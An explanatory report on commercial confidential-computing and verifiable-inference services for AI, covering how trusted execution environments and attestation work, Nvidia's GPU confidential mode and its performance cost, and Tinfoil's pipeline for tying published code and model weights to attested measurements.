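# Commercial confidential-computing and verifiable-inference services for AI

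## What these services sell and how attestation works

Confidential-computing services for AI run a model inside a protected part of a processor and give customers signed evidence of which software handles their data. Verifiable-inference services let an outsider check that a stated model produced a given answer. Some use the same protected hardware, while others rely on mathematical proofs, fingerprints of the model's internal values or repeated runs. Nvidia began shipping its first graphics chip with these protections in July 2023, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists NEAR AI Cloud, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes as providers already in production, and Microsoft's Azure cloud as offering a preview version.

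### The problem: a model has to read the prompt

Encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but the data normally has to be decrypted before a computer can work on it. To answer a prompt, a language model multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by its weights, the billions of numbers fixed during training. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that these operations need the unencrypted values of both. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are still far too slow for models of this size.

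On an ordinary cloud server, the prompt sits in memory as plain text. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, describes how it can be read there by the host operating system, by the hypervisor (the program that splits one physical machine into several virtual ones) and by anyone with privileged access. The customer therefore has to trust the operator, the company or person running the machine. Some large customers have become warier of doing so. Kerner relays reports from September 2026 that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in its data-retention policy. Confidential computing tries to prevent the operator from reading the data, whereas a contract can punish a broken promise afterwards.

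### The protected environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE), which many firms call an enclave, is a part of a processor that prevents the rest of the machine from reading or altering the code and data inside it. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that "the hypervisor and host operating system never possess", according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

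TEEs differ in how much software they enclose. Intel SGX encloses part of a single program, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP enclose a whole virtual computer with its own operating system, known as a confidential virtual machine. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues explain in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* that a small enclave leaves less code to trust but often forces developers to restructure their software, while a virtual machine runs existing software with few changes but brings a large, changing body of code inside the boundary. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses a confidential virtual machine for the encrypted version of its Model Vault service, paired with Nvidia graphics chips that have their own protections.

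In *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, Powell (2022) assumes that the cloud company may run a malicious hypervisor, attach malicious devices, misconfigure the platform or start the customer's machine from an altered image. AMD's design relies on the cloud company only to keep the machine running.

The operator chooses which program to start, so hiding memory from the operator is not enough to protect a customer's data. Allen and colleagues give the example of a medical question sent over a perfectly private channel to a program written to forward it to an insurance company. The customer therefore needs to know which program is inside the TEE. Attestation provides evidence, signed by the hardware, of the software and settings with which a machine started.

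Attestation depends on measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of software or configuration, recorded by the hardware. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that gives the same number. The checker compares the measurement with the number it expects, called a reference value, which it gets from a source it trusts.

Both rely on a root of trust, the key or component on which every later check depends. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference document for internet engineers, uses the term for components that produce no evidence about themselves, so a checker has to accept them on someone's endorsement, usually the manufacturer's. On an AMD processor, the signing key is derived from a secret unique to the chip and the version numbers of its firmware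 (the chip's built-in low-level software), and AMD certifies that key. Because the key depends on the version numbers, a machine with old firmware cannot sign as though it had new firmware.

### One attestation, step by step

Attestation is an exchange between the machine and a verifier, the party or program that checks the evidence. The verifier may be an app on the customer's own computer.

1. The verifier invents a fresh random number, which engineers call a nonce, and sends it to the machine.
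2. Software inside the TEE creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and passes the processor a hash that covers the public key and the random number. AMD reserves a 64-byte field in its reports for such data.
3. The processor produces a report with the measurements, the firmware versions and that hash, and signs it. On Intel machines a small enclave does the signing, after checking that the report came from the same host.
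4. The machine returns the signed report and the public key.
5. The verifier checks the signature chain, the random number, the firmware version, the measurements and the key. If all five pass, it encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the private key can read it, and sends it.

The signature check follows the certificates from the key that signed the report up to the chipmaker's own certificate. A program that imitates a TEE fails because it has no key certified by the chipmaker. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* lists two short commands that a customer with an AMD machine on Amazon's cloud can use for this step. enclaive's account of the Intel version also includes a check for revoked certificates.

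The random number prevents replay. Without it, an operator could record an accurate report on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. Birkholz and colleagues explain that the random number proves the hardware signed after the request arrived, but the signed values may be much older, for instance from start-up.

Firmware versions matter because researchers keep finding flaws in processors, and a genuine chip without the latest fixes may leak the data it holds. The information a verifier needs to check the firmware version goes stale quickly, and Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* sets its expiry at 30 days from download.

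The attestation report contains a hash of a public key, which the customer compares with the key used for their connection. Without this check, an operator could run one honest TEE and one ordinary server, connect customers to the ordinary server, and read every prompt while supplying valid reports from the TEE. The check prevents this because the operator's own key would not match the hash. SecretVM, a hosting product, puts a fingerprint of the server's web certificate into each report for the same reason. Otherwise, as the Secret Network Foundation writes in *Verification by Default* (2026), a customer would learn only that "a genuine TDX VM exists somewhere on the network".

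Customers can have another company check the attestation for them. Intel offers this service through Intel Trust Authority, and Cohere has registered its reference values there. The Secret Network Foundation, which also uses the service, argues that a cloud company should not certify its own machines. That is a fair point, but when the machine has an Intel processor, Intel is both the outside verifier and the chip's maker.

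Sellers differ in how often they repeat the exchange. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes it as typically happening once, at start-up, before the machine receives any secrets. Cohere's director of serving inference told Kerner that every request returns a report, but Kerner could not establish whether verification happens at each request or only when the machine boots. If the exchange happens only once, later messages remain safe as long as they travel over a connection that ends at the attested key and nothing inside the TEE has gone wrong since.

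### A toy example

Suppose a machine starts from four files, each represented by a number: 412 for the firmware, 87 for the operating-system kernel, 230 for the settings file and 655 for the program that runs the model. The processor keeps a running digest that begins at 0. For each file, it multiplies the digest by 37, adds the file's number and keeps the last three digits.

- Firmware: 37 × 0 + 412 = 412, so the digest is 412.
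- Kernel: 37 × 412 + 87 = 15,331, so the digest is 331.
- Settings file: 37 × 331 + 230 = 12,477, so the digest is 477.
- Model program: 37 × 477 + 655 = 18,304, so the digest is 304.

The developer publishes 304 as the reference value. Suppose the operator then edits the settings file so that the server keeps a copy of every prompt, which changes the file's number from 230 to 231. The third digest becomes 478, and the fourth becomes 341 because 37 × 478 + 655 = 18,341. The processor signs a report containing 341. The verifier rejects the report because 341 does not match 304, even though the signature is genuine, the random number is fresh and the firmware is current. The prompt therefore never leaves the customer's computer.

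An operator could defeat this check by also changing the model program's number from 655 to 618, which brings the total back to 18,304. Real hash functions are designed to make such a compensating change infeasible to find. Otherwise the toy example is close to practice. AMD's processors compute each new digest by hashing the old digest together with the next page of memory and some information about that page.

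The check covers only what somebody chose to measure. Secret Network hashes the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the file systems and the file that lists the programs to start, in sequence. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a design that extends attestation to start-up commands and attached storage. If a settings file is outside the measured set, an operator can rewrite it without changing the digest, so a buyer needs to know which items are measured as well as the expected hash. According to the documentation for Phala, another hosting service, customers can check only the application by comparing the measurement of its configuration, or check the whole platform by also comparing the measurements of the operating system, the boot chain and the firmware.

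### Where reference values come from

If the seller alone supplies the reference value, a match shows only that the machine runs what the seller meant it to run. Customers who want more assurance have to connect the hash to readable source code. A reproducible build makes this possible because it produces an identical program each time, so an outsider can compile the published source, hash the result and compare it with the attested measurement.

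Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues doubt that ordinary users will ever review a service's code themselves. Review takes time and expertise, cloud services often change weekly, and reviewers miss serious flaws for years. Waiting for every user to review each update would also delay urgent security fixes. They propose a transparency log instead, a public append-only record in which a company cannot quietly change past entries. The developer signs a statement about each new version of its program, and the log adds the statement and returns a receipt. The customer's software refuses to connect to any machine whose program has no receipt.

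The log is most useful against an attack on a single person. A service might, perhaps under pressure from a local authority, send one user's requests to a special version of the program that copies everything to a third party. That version could be properly signed and attested, so the user would notice nothing. With a log, the operator has to publish the special version where any auditor may find it. The web already uses this approach for the certificates that identify sites, with more than ten billion entries logged. The log deters attacks but does not stop a bad program from running, and it helps only if somebody competent reads it. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect only a limited number of organisations to do so, on behalf of everyone else.

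### Secrecy of the prompt, secrecy of the model, proof of the answer

Sellers tend to put three different goods under words like "confidential" and "verifiable", and a service may offer one without the others.

A customer with sensitive documents wants to keep the prompt and the answer secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare this to an encrypted channel that ends at the model itself, so that neither the cloud company nor other programs on the host can access it.

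The model's owner wants to keep the weights secret because they were expensive to train and a thief could run them without restriction. This matters when a developer places its model in another company's cloud or on a customer's own premises. The usual protection is attested key release, in which the owner ships the weights encrypted and its server releases the decryption key only after the receiving machine passes attestation. Here the model's owner is the verifier, and the customer may be the party it distrusts. The company that owns the machines also cannot assume that the software sent to it is harmless, as NVIDIA notes in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*.

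The last thing these services sell is proof of which model answered. Without it, a provider could substitute a cheaper model, and a reader of the output might never know. Ordinary attestation does not fully prevent this. As *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explains, it certifies the installed software but does not guarantee later computation. A stronger form, proof of execution, ties a particular program to a particular input and output. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes something similar for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. Each evaluation would leave a signed record with hashes of the application and of the cleaned-up text, measurements of the model and the scoring rules, a timestamp and the output.

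With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show that a fixed set of weights produced an answer without revealing the weights. The provider still needs the unencrypted prompt to compute the proof, as Allen and colleagues point out, so the customer gets verification but no added privacy. A plain signature from the provider adds little assurance. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which presents a proof system, dismisses it as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

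### What a passing check leaves open

Attestation shows which code started, but a bug in that code can still leak prompts while every check passes. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect the most common compromises to occur inside the TEE, through buggy or malicious code or through keys leaked by side channels. A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as its timing.

The evidence also does not show whether the model answers well. As Bicakci writes, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." The term can mislead because RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also applies "attestation" to assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness, none of which hardware measurements establish.

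Some risks lie outside the boundary, such as an operator switching the machine off or delaying an update. NVIDIA says its reference design does not cover application flaws, attacks on availability, or networks and storage outside the enclave.

Finally, the whole process depends on the hardware. Allen and colleagues describe ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let an attacker with only software access extract secrets and forge attestations. They also observe that the protocol would not reveal whether a chipmaker had secretly helped a spy agency obtain valid signatures for a fake TEE. The agency could not necessarily read data in a TEE already in use, but it could add a fake one to a service's pool of machines. Custody, meaning who physically holds the hardware and protects it from tampering, needs separate evidence, because the TEEs in today's servers mainly defend against software attacks.

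### Who sells what

The sellers differ in which part of this chain they provide, and so in what they leave the customer to trust.

| Kind of seller | Examples | What the customer buys | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Intel, AMD, Nvidia | Processors with TEEs, and the keys and certificates behind attestation | The chipmaker's keys, firmware and design |
| Large clouds | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure | Rented confidential machines | The hardware and the cloud's physical security |
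| Inference start-ups | Tinfoil, Confidential AI | Ready-made access to models in TEEs | The hardware, its host and the start-up's code |
| Enterprise software firms | Fortanix | Tools that check a company's own machines and release keys to them | The hardware and the firm's checking software |
| Networks of independent hosts | Phala, Secret Network | TEE machines tied to a blockchain project | The hardware and the care of each host |
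| Sellers of proofs without TEEs | Modulus Labs | A mathematical proof that a fixed model gave the answer | The cryptography and the link between the fixed weights and the advertised model |

The rows overlap. Cohere, for example, develops models, rents out dedicated deployments of them and offers the encrypted version at the standard price. Fortanix (2026), which targets finance, health care, pharmaceuticals and government, reports from its own survey that 93% of AI leaders know that traditional encryption does not cover data during processing, but only half can fully verify protection at that stage. Fortanix sells verification, so it has an interest in this finding. Modulus Labs is an example of how small the market for proofs has been. Allen and colleagues cite its trading bot as a practical use, and its benchmark took about a minute to prove one run of a model with some 18 million parameters.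 A large language model is thousands of times larger.

### Hardware-enabled governance

Hardware-enabled governance means using features of chips to verify or enforce rules on how AI is developed and used. In a simple version, a regulator takes the customer's place as verifier and compares signed measurements from the chips in a data centre with a list of approved software. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the stage where models answer requests, and sorts them into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen use technology already in commercial production. The paper's ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven sampled. A seller of confidential inference profits from honest evidence, but an operator subject to an unwelcome rule may profit from faking it. Ansari judges the technology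 ready only where the operator cooperates and the users have low to medium capability, and finds none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the machines itself.

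## Nvidia: attestation for the chips that run the models

Most sellers of confidential inference run their models on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of a language model's arithmetic. A confidential virtual machine protects data in the main processor (CPU) and its memory, but that protection ordinarily ends when the data moves to another device. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPU, and customers can use it without rewriting their programs. Nvidia introduced the mode in its Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and Rubin.

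Few clouds offered the H100's confidential-computing mode at first. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found it in production only at Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven providers adopting Nvidia's technology, including CoreWeave, IBM Cloud and Lambda.

### From a fused key to a signed report

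Nvidia burns a unique signing key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. Nvidia says the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the steps that follow on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study from IBM Research and Ohio State University. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) describe much the same sequence in *ENCLAVEX* for a platform they built on the H200.

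1. The GPU starts its firmware in stages. Each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next one before running it.
2. The GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to produce a second key pair, the attestation key. The fused key signs the public half. As on AMD's processors, the key therefore depends on the firmware.
3. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees a shared secret with the GPU. On an H100 the two sides derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds of traffic.
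4. The GPU returns a report containing the verifier's random number, 64 measurement records and the versions of its driver and firmware, and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier follows five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and checks with an Nvidia service that the company has not revoked any of them.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of reference values for that driver and that firmware, called reference integrity manifests, and compares every measurement with them.
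7. If everything matches, the customer's software marks the GPU as ready. Until then the driver accepts no work.

The driver supplies three of the five certificates, including the root. A tampered driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy instead.

The customer can run the verifier as a local tool inside the virtual machine or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. With the remote service, Nvidia verifies its own chips, as Intel does with its service. The local tool avoids that but still gets its reference values and revocation notices from Nvidia. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the firmware to match a measurement to source code, because Nvidia keeps most of the source private.

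A passing report shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU is running firmware that Nvidia approved, with the protections switched on. It does not identify the model or the program that handles prompts. That evidence has to come from the CPU's attestation.

A customer who skips attestation could also miss that a GPU is running in developer mode. Nvidia provides this mode, which keeps the encryption but reopens the chip's performance counters, and those could help an attacker infer what the GPU is doing. Attestation reveals the mode. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), the chip is already marked "ready" when it starts in developer mode, so a customer who relies on that mark alone would not know the mode is on.

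### Why the GPU needs a protected CPU

A prompt reaches the CPU first. The virtual machine decrypts it, the inference software prepares it, and Nvidia's driver passes it to the GPU over an encrypted link. The driver also holds the keys for that link. A malicious host that could read the virtual machine's memory would see the prompts and could decrypt everything sent to the GPU, while the GPU's attestation reports would remain valid.

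Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), therefore requires an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV. It recommends AMD's newer SEV-SNP, which also guards against tampering with memory. Gu and colleagues treat any compromise of the virtual machine as a compromise of the GPU's protection, and cite twelve studies of security flaws in the AMD and Intel designs.

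Even a sound CPU does not protect data from someone with legitimate access to the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software many clouds use to manage programs across machines, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. Their platform extends measurement and attested key release to the AI application itself, and disables the functions that let an administrator copy the application's memory.

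The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer, a shared area that the host can see. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Results return the same way. Each message carries an authentication code and depends on a running counter, so altering a message or replaying an old one causes an error. Transferring data this way accounts for part of the slowdown.

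The CPU and GPU reports must also come from the same machine, since an attacker could otherwise present a genuine GPU report from another one.

### What each generation protects

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers, with a direct encrypted route planned | Encrypted direct links |
| GPU to GPU | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
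| Memory on the GPU package | Not encrypted | Sources disagree | Nvidia claims protection without describing encryption |
| GPUs in one protected group | One, or eight with unencrypted links between them | Up to eight | 72 |
| Required CPU | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | Nvidia's Vera |

The H100 leaves data unencrypted in its high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same sealed package as the processor. Nvidia's threat model includes basic physical attacks, such as probing the connection between CPU and GPU, but excludes sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues consider an attack on the package memory difficult and likely to destroy the chip, which is a reasonable assessment for a thief with an hour in a data centre but less reassuring when the adversary owns thousands of the chips and can risk destroying some.

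The links between H100s are a more practical weakness. Nvidia's first software release allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, which ruled out models too large for a single chip. A later mode puts eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them in one virtual machine, but Nvidia left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. Someone able to tap those links or switches might read or alter that traffic, which includes intermediate results computed from customers' prompts.

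Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs, but software support came later than the hardware. According to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, B200 customers could still use only one GPU per virtual machine. By 2026 Nvidia listed support for up to eight. It is less clear whether Blackwell also encrypts the memory inside its package. Chrapek and colleagues state that it does, but they had no Blackwell chip to test, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe only the encrypted links. Nvidia documents memory encryption for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, which keeps its memory outside the package.

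Blackwell also has circuitry for a direct encrypted connection to the CPU, which would remove the bounce buffer once the CPU, firmware and drivers all support it. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained initial support only in February 2026. A benchmark dated June 2026 still used bounce buffers.

Nvidia describes a protected environment for Rubin that spans a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own Vera CPUs, with encrypted traffic between CPUs and GPUs, among GPUs, and to other devices. Vera's predecessor, Grace, has no confidential computing support, according to the same document. This suggests the many Blackwell racks built around Grace cannot host the protected virtual machine that confidential computing needs, regardless of what their GPUs support. Customers can attest Rubin machines without contacting Nvidia each time by using stored results or a fully disconnected set-up.

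Nvidia says the Rubin rack is in full production, but so far the public account of its security comes from the company. Attesting a rack is also harder than attesting a chip. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, named open problems in the abstract of a conference talk that June: implementations differ across the industry, standards for attestation policy have gaps, and the parts have to be tied together so that nobody can substitute one or relay its evidence from elsewhere. The abstract also describes extending attestation to monitor whole fleets, which is relevant to later attempts to prove where a chip is.

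### What outsiders could examine

Gu and colleagues worked on a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s. Their software supported only one GPU per virtual machine, so they tested a single H100 and none of the links between chips. They added monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source drivers, intercepted the calls that its closed-source software made to a common encryption library, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. They could not observe the firmware inside the GPU. It is publicly unclear which internal processor produces the attestation report, because an Nvidia talk names one and the patents name another.

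Their first experiment tested the barrier that stops the host from controlling the GPU. A program read every address in the 16-megabyte window through which a host normally reaches the chip's control registers, about 4.2 million reads. Turning protection on cut the share of addresses that returned a value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses. The barrier works, but Nvidia has not published what most of these registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why the remaining ones need to stay open.

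They traced six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. Most of the bulk data and commands they could observe were encrypted or signed, but some of the surrounding information was not.

- **Control messages.** The driver encrypts the contents but leaves headers and queue positions readable. A malicious host could follow which commands are in progress. It could also change the positions so that the GPU receives commands in the wrong order, twice or not at all.
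- **Memory wiping.** The driver signs its commands to erase GPU memory, so a host cannot forge them. The signal that reports completion has no protection, and a host could tamper with it.
- **Memory transfers.** Large transfers take measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size.

Two more routes, for memory faults and for memory shared between CPU and GPU, exposed similar bookkeeping. The sixth matters most to customers. It belongs to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and carries the model weights, the user's data and the programs that the GPU runs. The part of CUDA that handles these transfers is closed-source. The researchers saw it fetch the expected encryption keys but could only infer how it uses them, so outsiders know less about this route than about any other.

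None of the findings amounts to reading a prompt or stealing a model, and the team reported all of them to Nvidia before publication. The leaks the team confirmed are modest for a customer who wants privacy. The ability to drop or reorder commands matters more if a regulator relies on the hardware to show that a computation ran as described, because the operator may then gain by interfering.

### The cost in speed

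Four sets of tests cover the chips now in use. Chrapek and colleagues rented an H100 from Azure, Schambach and colleagues ran an H200, and NVIDIA tested the B300. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which covers the B200, comes from Confidential AI, an inference start-up with an interest in low overhead figures. But the paper's method is careful, since each comparison used the same server and model files and changed only the confidential-computing protection.

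| Hardware | Model (billions of parameters) | Software | Throughput lost to protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, AMD CPU | Llama 2 (7) | vLLM | 4.4–7.5% |
| One H200, Intel CPU | Llama 3.1 (8) | TensorRT-LLM | 35.0–62.8% |
| One B200, Intel CPU | Qwen3 (8) | SGLang as shipped | 34.4–38.9% |
| One B200, Intel CPU | Qwen2.5 (72) | SGLang with fixes | Under 1% at most loads, 6.5% at worst |
| Eight B200s, Intel CPU | MiniMax-M2.7 (229) | SGLang with fixes | About 3% |
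| B300 server, Intel CPU | Qwen3.5 (397) | SGLang with fixes | 1.0–7.5% |

Throughput here means the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) produced each second. vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM are programs that serve models to many users at once.

Nvidia's headline figure is "up to 98%" of normal speed. In its own table, the average loss across seven load levels, from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, was 4.9% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and 2.8% with prompts of 8,192. These losses are small, but a buyer should plan for about 95% of normal speed and treat 98% as a good case.

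The B200 tests suggest an explanation for the apparently contradictory H200 result. The shipped version of SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step. With protection on, the GPU has to wait for that copy. Confidential AI moved the copying to a separate worker, which cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds and matched the unprotected speed. The two B200 rows in the table use different models, so those rows alone do not isolate the effect of the fix. Schambach and colleagues did not look for the cause of their slowdown, but they used a small model, short prompts and older serving software, all of which would make it worse.

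The H100's early figures are now mostly of historical interest. When Nvidia introduced confidential computing on the chip, the encrypted path between CPU and GPU carried about 4 gigabytes a second. The B200 benchmark reached about 10 in one test, but a separate comparison in the same paper gives 3.5, against 51.6 without protection. Either way, the weights cross that path only once, when the model loads, and then stay in GPU memory.

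A GPU is not always necessary. Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama 2 entirely on Intel CPUs, where Intel's TEEs reduced throughput by 4.8% to 10.7% on a single processor. On two processors, TDX reduced it by 12% to 24%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU at small batch sizes, and the same at 128 simultaneous requests. The CPU's cost advantage is limited to small models under light load. The researchers also consider encrypted main memory a security advantage over the H100. Intel supplied hardware for the study.

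### Why the cost shrinks, and when it does not

The GPU works on unencrypted data inside its own protected memory, so the arithmetic runs at full speed. The slowdown comes from communication, including the CPU's instructions to the GPU. Launching a piece of work on the B200 took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it.

These small delays add up over many launches. Confidential AI ran a 9-billion-parameter model that wrote eight answers at once, producing one token for each answer at every step. Each step needed about 185 launches, which added roughly 2.28 milliseconds. An unprotected step took 4.51 milliseconds, so protection made it about 50% longer. If a larger model or a larger batch of requests stretched the unprotected step to 15 milliseconds, the number of launches would hardly change, so the same 2.28 milliseconds would add only 15%. At 45 milliseconds, it would add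 5%.

Software can also reduce the number of launches. Nvidia's tools let a program record a sequence of GPU work and replay it with a single instruction. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long, but 1.04 times as long when the whole step was recorded.

Models that need several GPUs also lose performance to encrypting the traffic between them. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of the B200 links by 11% to 18%, and a small write from one GPU to another took about four times as long. Larger batches do not spread this overhead out, because they create more traffic to encrypt. In Nvidia's B300 tests with shorter prompts, the performance loss rose from 2.0% at 4 simultaneous requests to 7.5% at 128, then fell to 4.6% at 256.

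The loss depends heavily on how much data the GPUs exchange. GPUs that share each layer of the calculation send one another large amounts of data while the model reads a prompt, and much less while it writes the answer. With a 1,024-token prompt on eight B200s, the loss fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048. A service that mostly classifies long documents with one-word replies would see a loss closer to 14.4%. Operators can also reduce the loss by splitting the work across fewer GPUs. MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 1.5% on four GPUs instead of 3% on eight, and the four delivered 94% of the eight's throughput.

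Confidential mode slows training more because the GPUs exchange data constantly. In Confidential AI's tests on eight B200s, steps took 13% longer for a dense model and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. With a lower-precision number format, the dense model's slowdown was 24%. Any rule that required developers to train in this mode would slow training noticeably, and neither larger batches nor the software fixes would eliminate the slowdown.

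The published tests also cover only a single server. Confidential mode prevents GPUs in different machines from exchanging data directly over a network, as they usually do, so the data has to go through the CPUs and the slow encrypted path. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection. Confidential AI did not measure this case on Blackwell, so its low figures are weak evidence about services that spread one model over several servers or use separate machines to read prompts and write answers.

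## Tinfoil: one private request from published code to answer

Tinfoil, a US start-up, runs open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) inside TEEs. In Tinfoil's *Launch HN*, a May 2025 post on the Hacker News forum, the founders said they wanted to remove the need to trust either the cloud provider or Tinfoil itself. The company sells a chat app, an inference service for developers that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and Containers, which runs a customer's own program in a TEE. According to Tinfoil's *Changelog*, the models on offer in November 2026 included Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The machines combine AMD or Intel processors with Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

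Tinfoil publishes its security-critical code and documents each step in handling a request, so a reader can follow one from start to finish. Nearly all of this detail comes from Tinfoil itself, though outsiders can test much of it. The billing and account systems are closed source and run outside the TEE.

### From a configuration file to a public log

Each model has its own public GitHub repository. According to Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure*, a configuration file there fixes everything the TEE will run. It contains hashes for the firmware, system image and model weights, lists the packaged programs to start (such as vLLM, the inference server), and sets the machine's memory and number of processors.

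When Tinfoil publishes a new release of this file, three things happen.

1. GitHub's servers run a public script that assembles the machine from the configuration file and computes the measurements a genuine processor would report for it.
2. The script signs those measurements with a certificate from Sigstore, a signing service and transparency log managed by the Linux Foundation. The certificate identifies the GitHub build process that requested it.
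3. Sigstore adds the signed record to its log.

Customers' software later uses the logged measurements as reference values. Each log entry also identifies the repository, the exact version of the source code and the build tools.

The log shows which program GitHub built, but a compromised build server could have added something not in the source code. Tinfoil therefore makes the system image reproducible. Rebuilding the image takes too long to do at every connection, so the customer's software relies on the log, and rebuilding happens only in occasional audits.

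According to Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*, the log also makes it hard for a court or government to secretly force the company to add a backdoor.

### Starting the machine

A Tinfoil machine goes through these steps before it accepts a prompt.

1. The processor measures the firmware, the first code to run.
2. The firmware loads the operating-system kernel and a small start-up file system, which the measurement also covers. So does the kernel's command line, a string of settings that includes the hash of the configuration file.
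3. A start-up program hashes the configuration file on the disk and compares the result with the hash on the command line.
4. The kernel attaches the disk that holds the weights and checks it against the hash in the configuration file.
5. The start-up program checks each GPU's attestation with Nvidia's own tool, to confirm that the GPU is in confidential-computing mode. If a GPU fails, the machine does not start.
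6. The inference server starts, along with the program that receives customers' connections.

The processor's signature directly covers only the first two steps. Software that the processor has already measured performs the later checks. The customer can therefore infer that the GPU passed without seeing its report, because the measured start-up program would otherwise have stopped. This inference depends on the program's GPU check being correct, since the measurement would not reveal a bug in it.

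The system disks are read-only and temporary files stay in memory, so by default nothing survives a restart. Tinfoil Containers customers can add an encrypted disk that keeps data between restarts. The host cannot read this disk but could replace it with an older copy. A program that keeps a list of cancelled passwords there, for example, might then accept passwords cancelled after that copy was made.

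### Tying the weights to the measurement

The weights load from disk after the processor has taken its measurements, so ordinary attestation would produce the same report whichever weights the machine then read. A provider could advertise one model and serve a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and computing. Tinfoil (2026) prevents this by attesting a short hash computed from all the weights, together with the kernel code that blocks any data not matching it.

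The short hash comes from a Merkle tree. A tool divides the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until a single 32-byte root hash remains. Every time a program reads a block from disk, dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel, hashes the block, follows the tree up to the root and compares the result with the expected value. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to detect changes to their system software.

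Suppose a tiny model fills four blocks, whose hashes are 120, 455, 308 and 761. This toy version joins two hashes by multiplying the first by 37, adding the second and keeping the last three digits.

- Blocks one and two: 37 × 120 + 455 = 4,895, which gives 895.
- Blocks three and four: 37 × 308 + 761 = 12,157, which gives 157.
- Root: 37 × 895 + 157 = 33,272, which gives 272.

The configuration file contains the root, 272. The operator then changes one weight in the third block, and the block's hash becomes 318. When the inference server asks for that block, the kernel hashes it and takes the two other numbers it needs, 761 and 895, from the stored tree. It computes 37 × 318 + 761 = 12,527, which gives 527, and then 37 × 895 + 527 = 33,642, which gives 642. Since 642 does not match 272, the kernel returns a read error and the server never receives the altered block.

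Editing the stored tree as well would not help, because real hash functions rule out such compensating changes. Changing the expected root to 642 would change the configuration file and therefore the measured command line, so the customer's software would refuse to connect.

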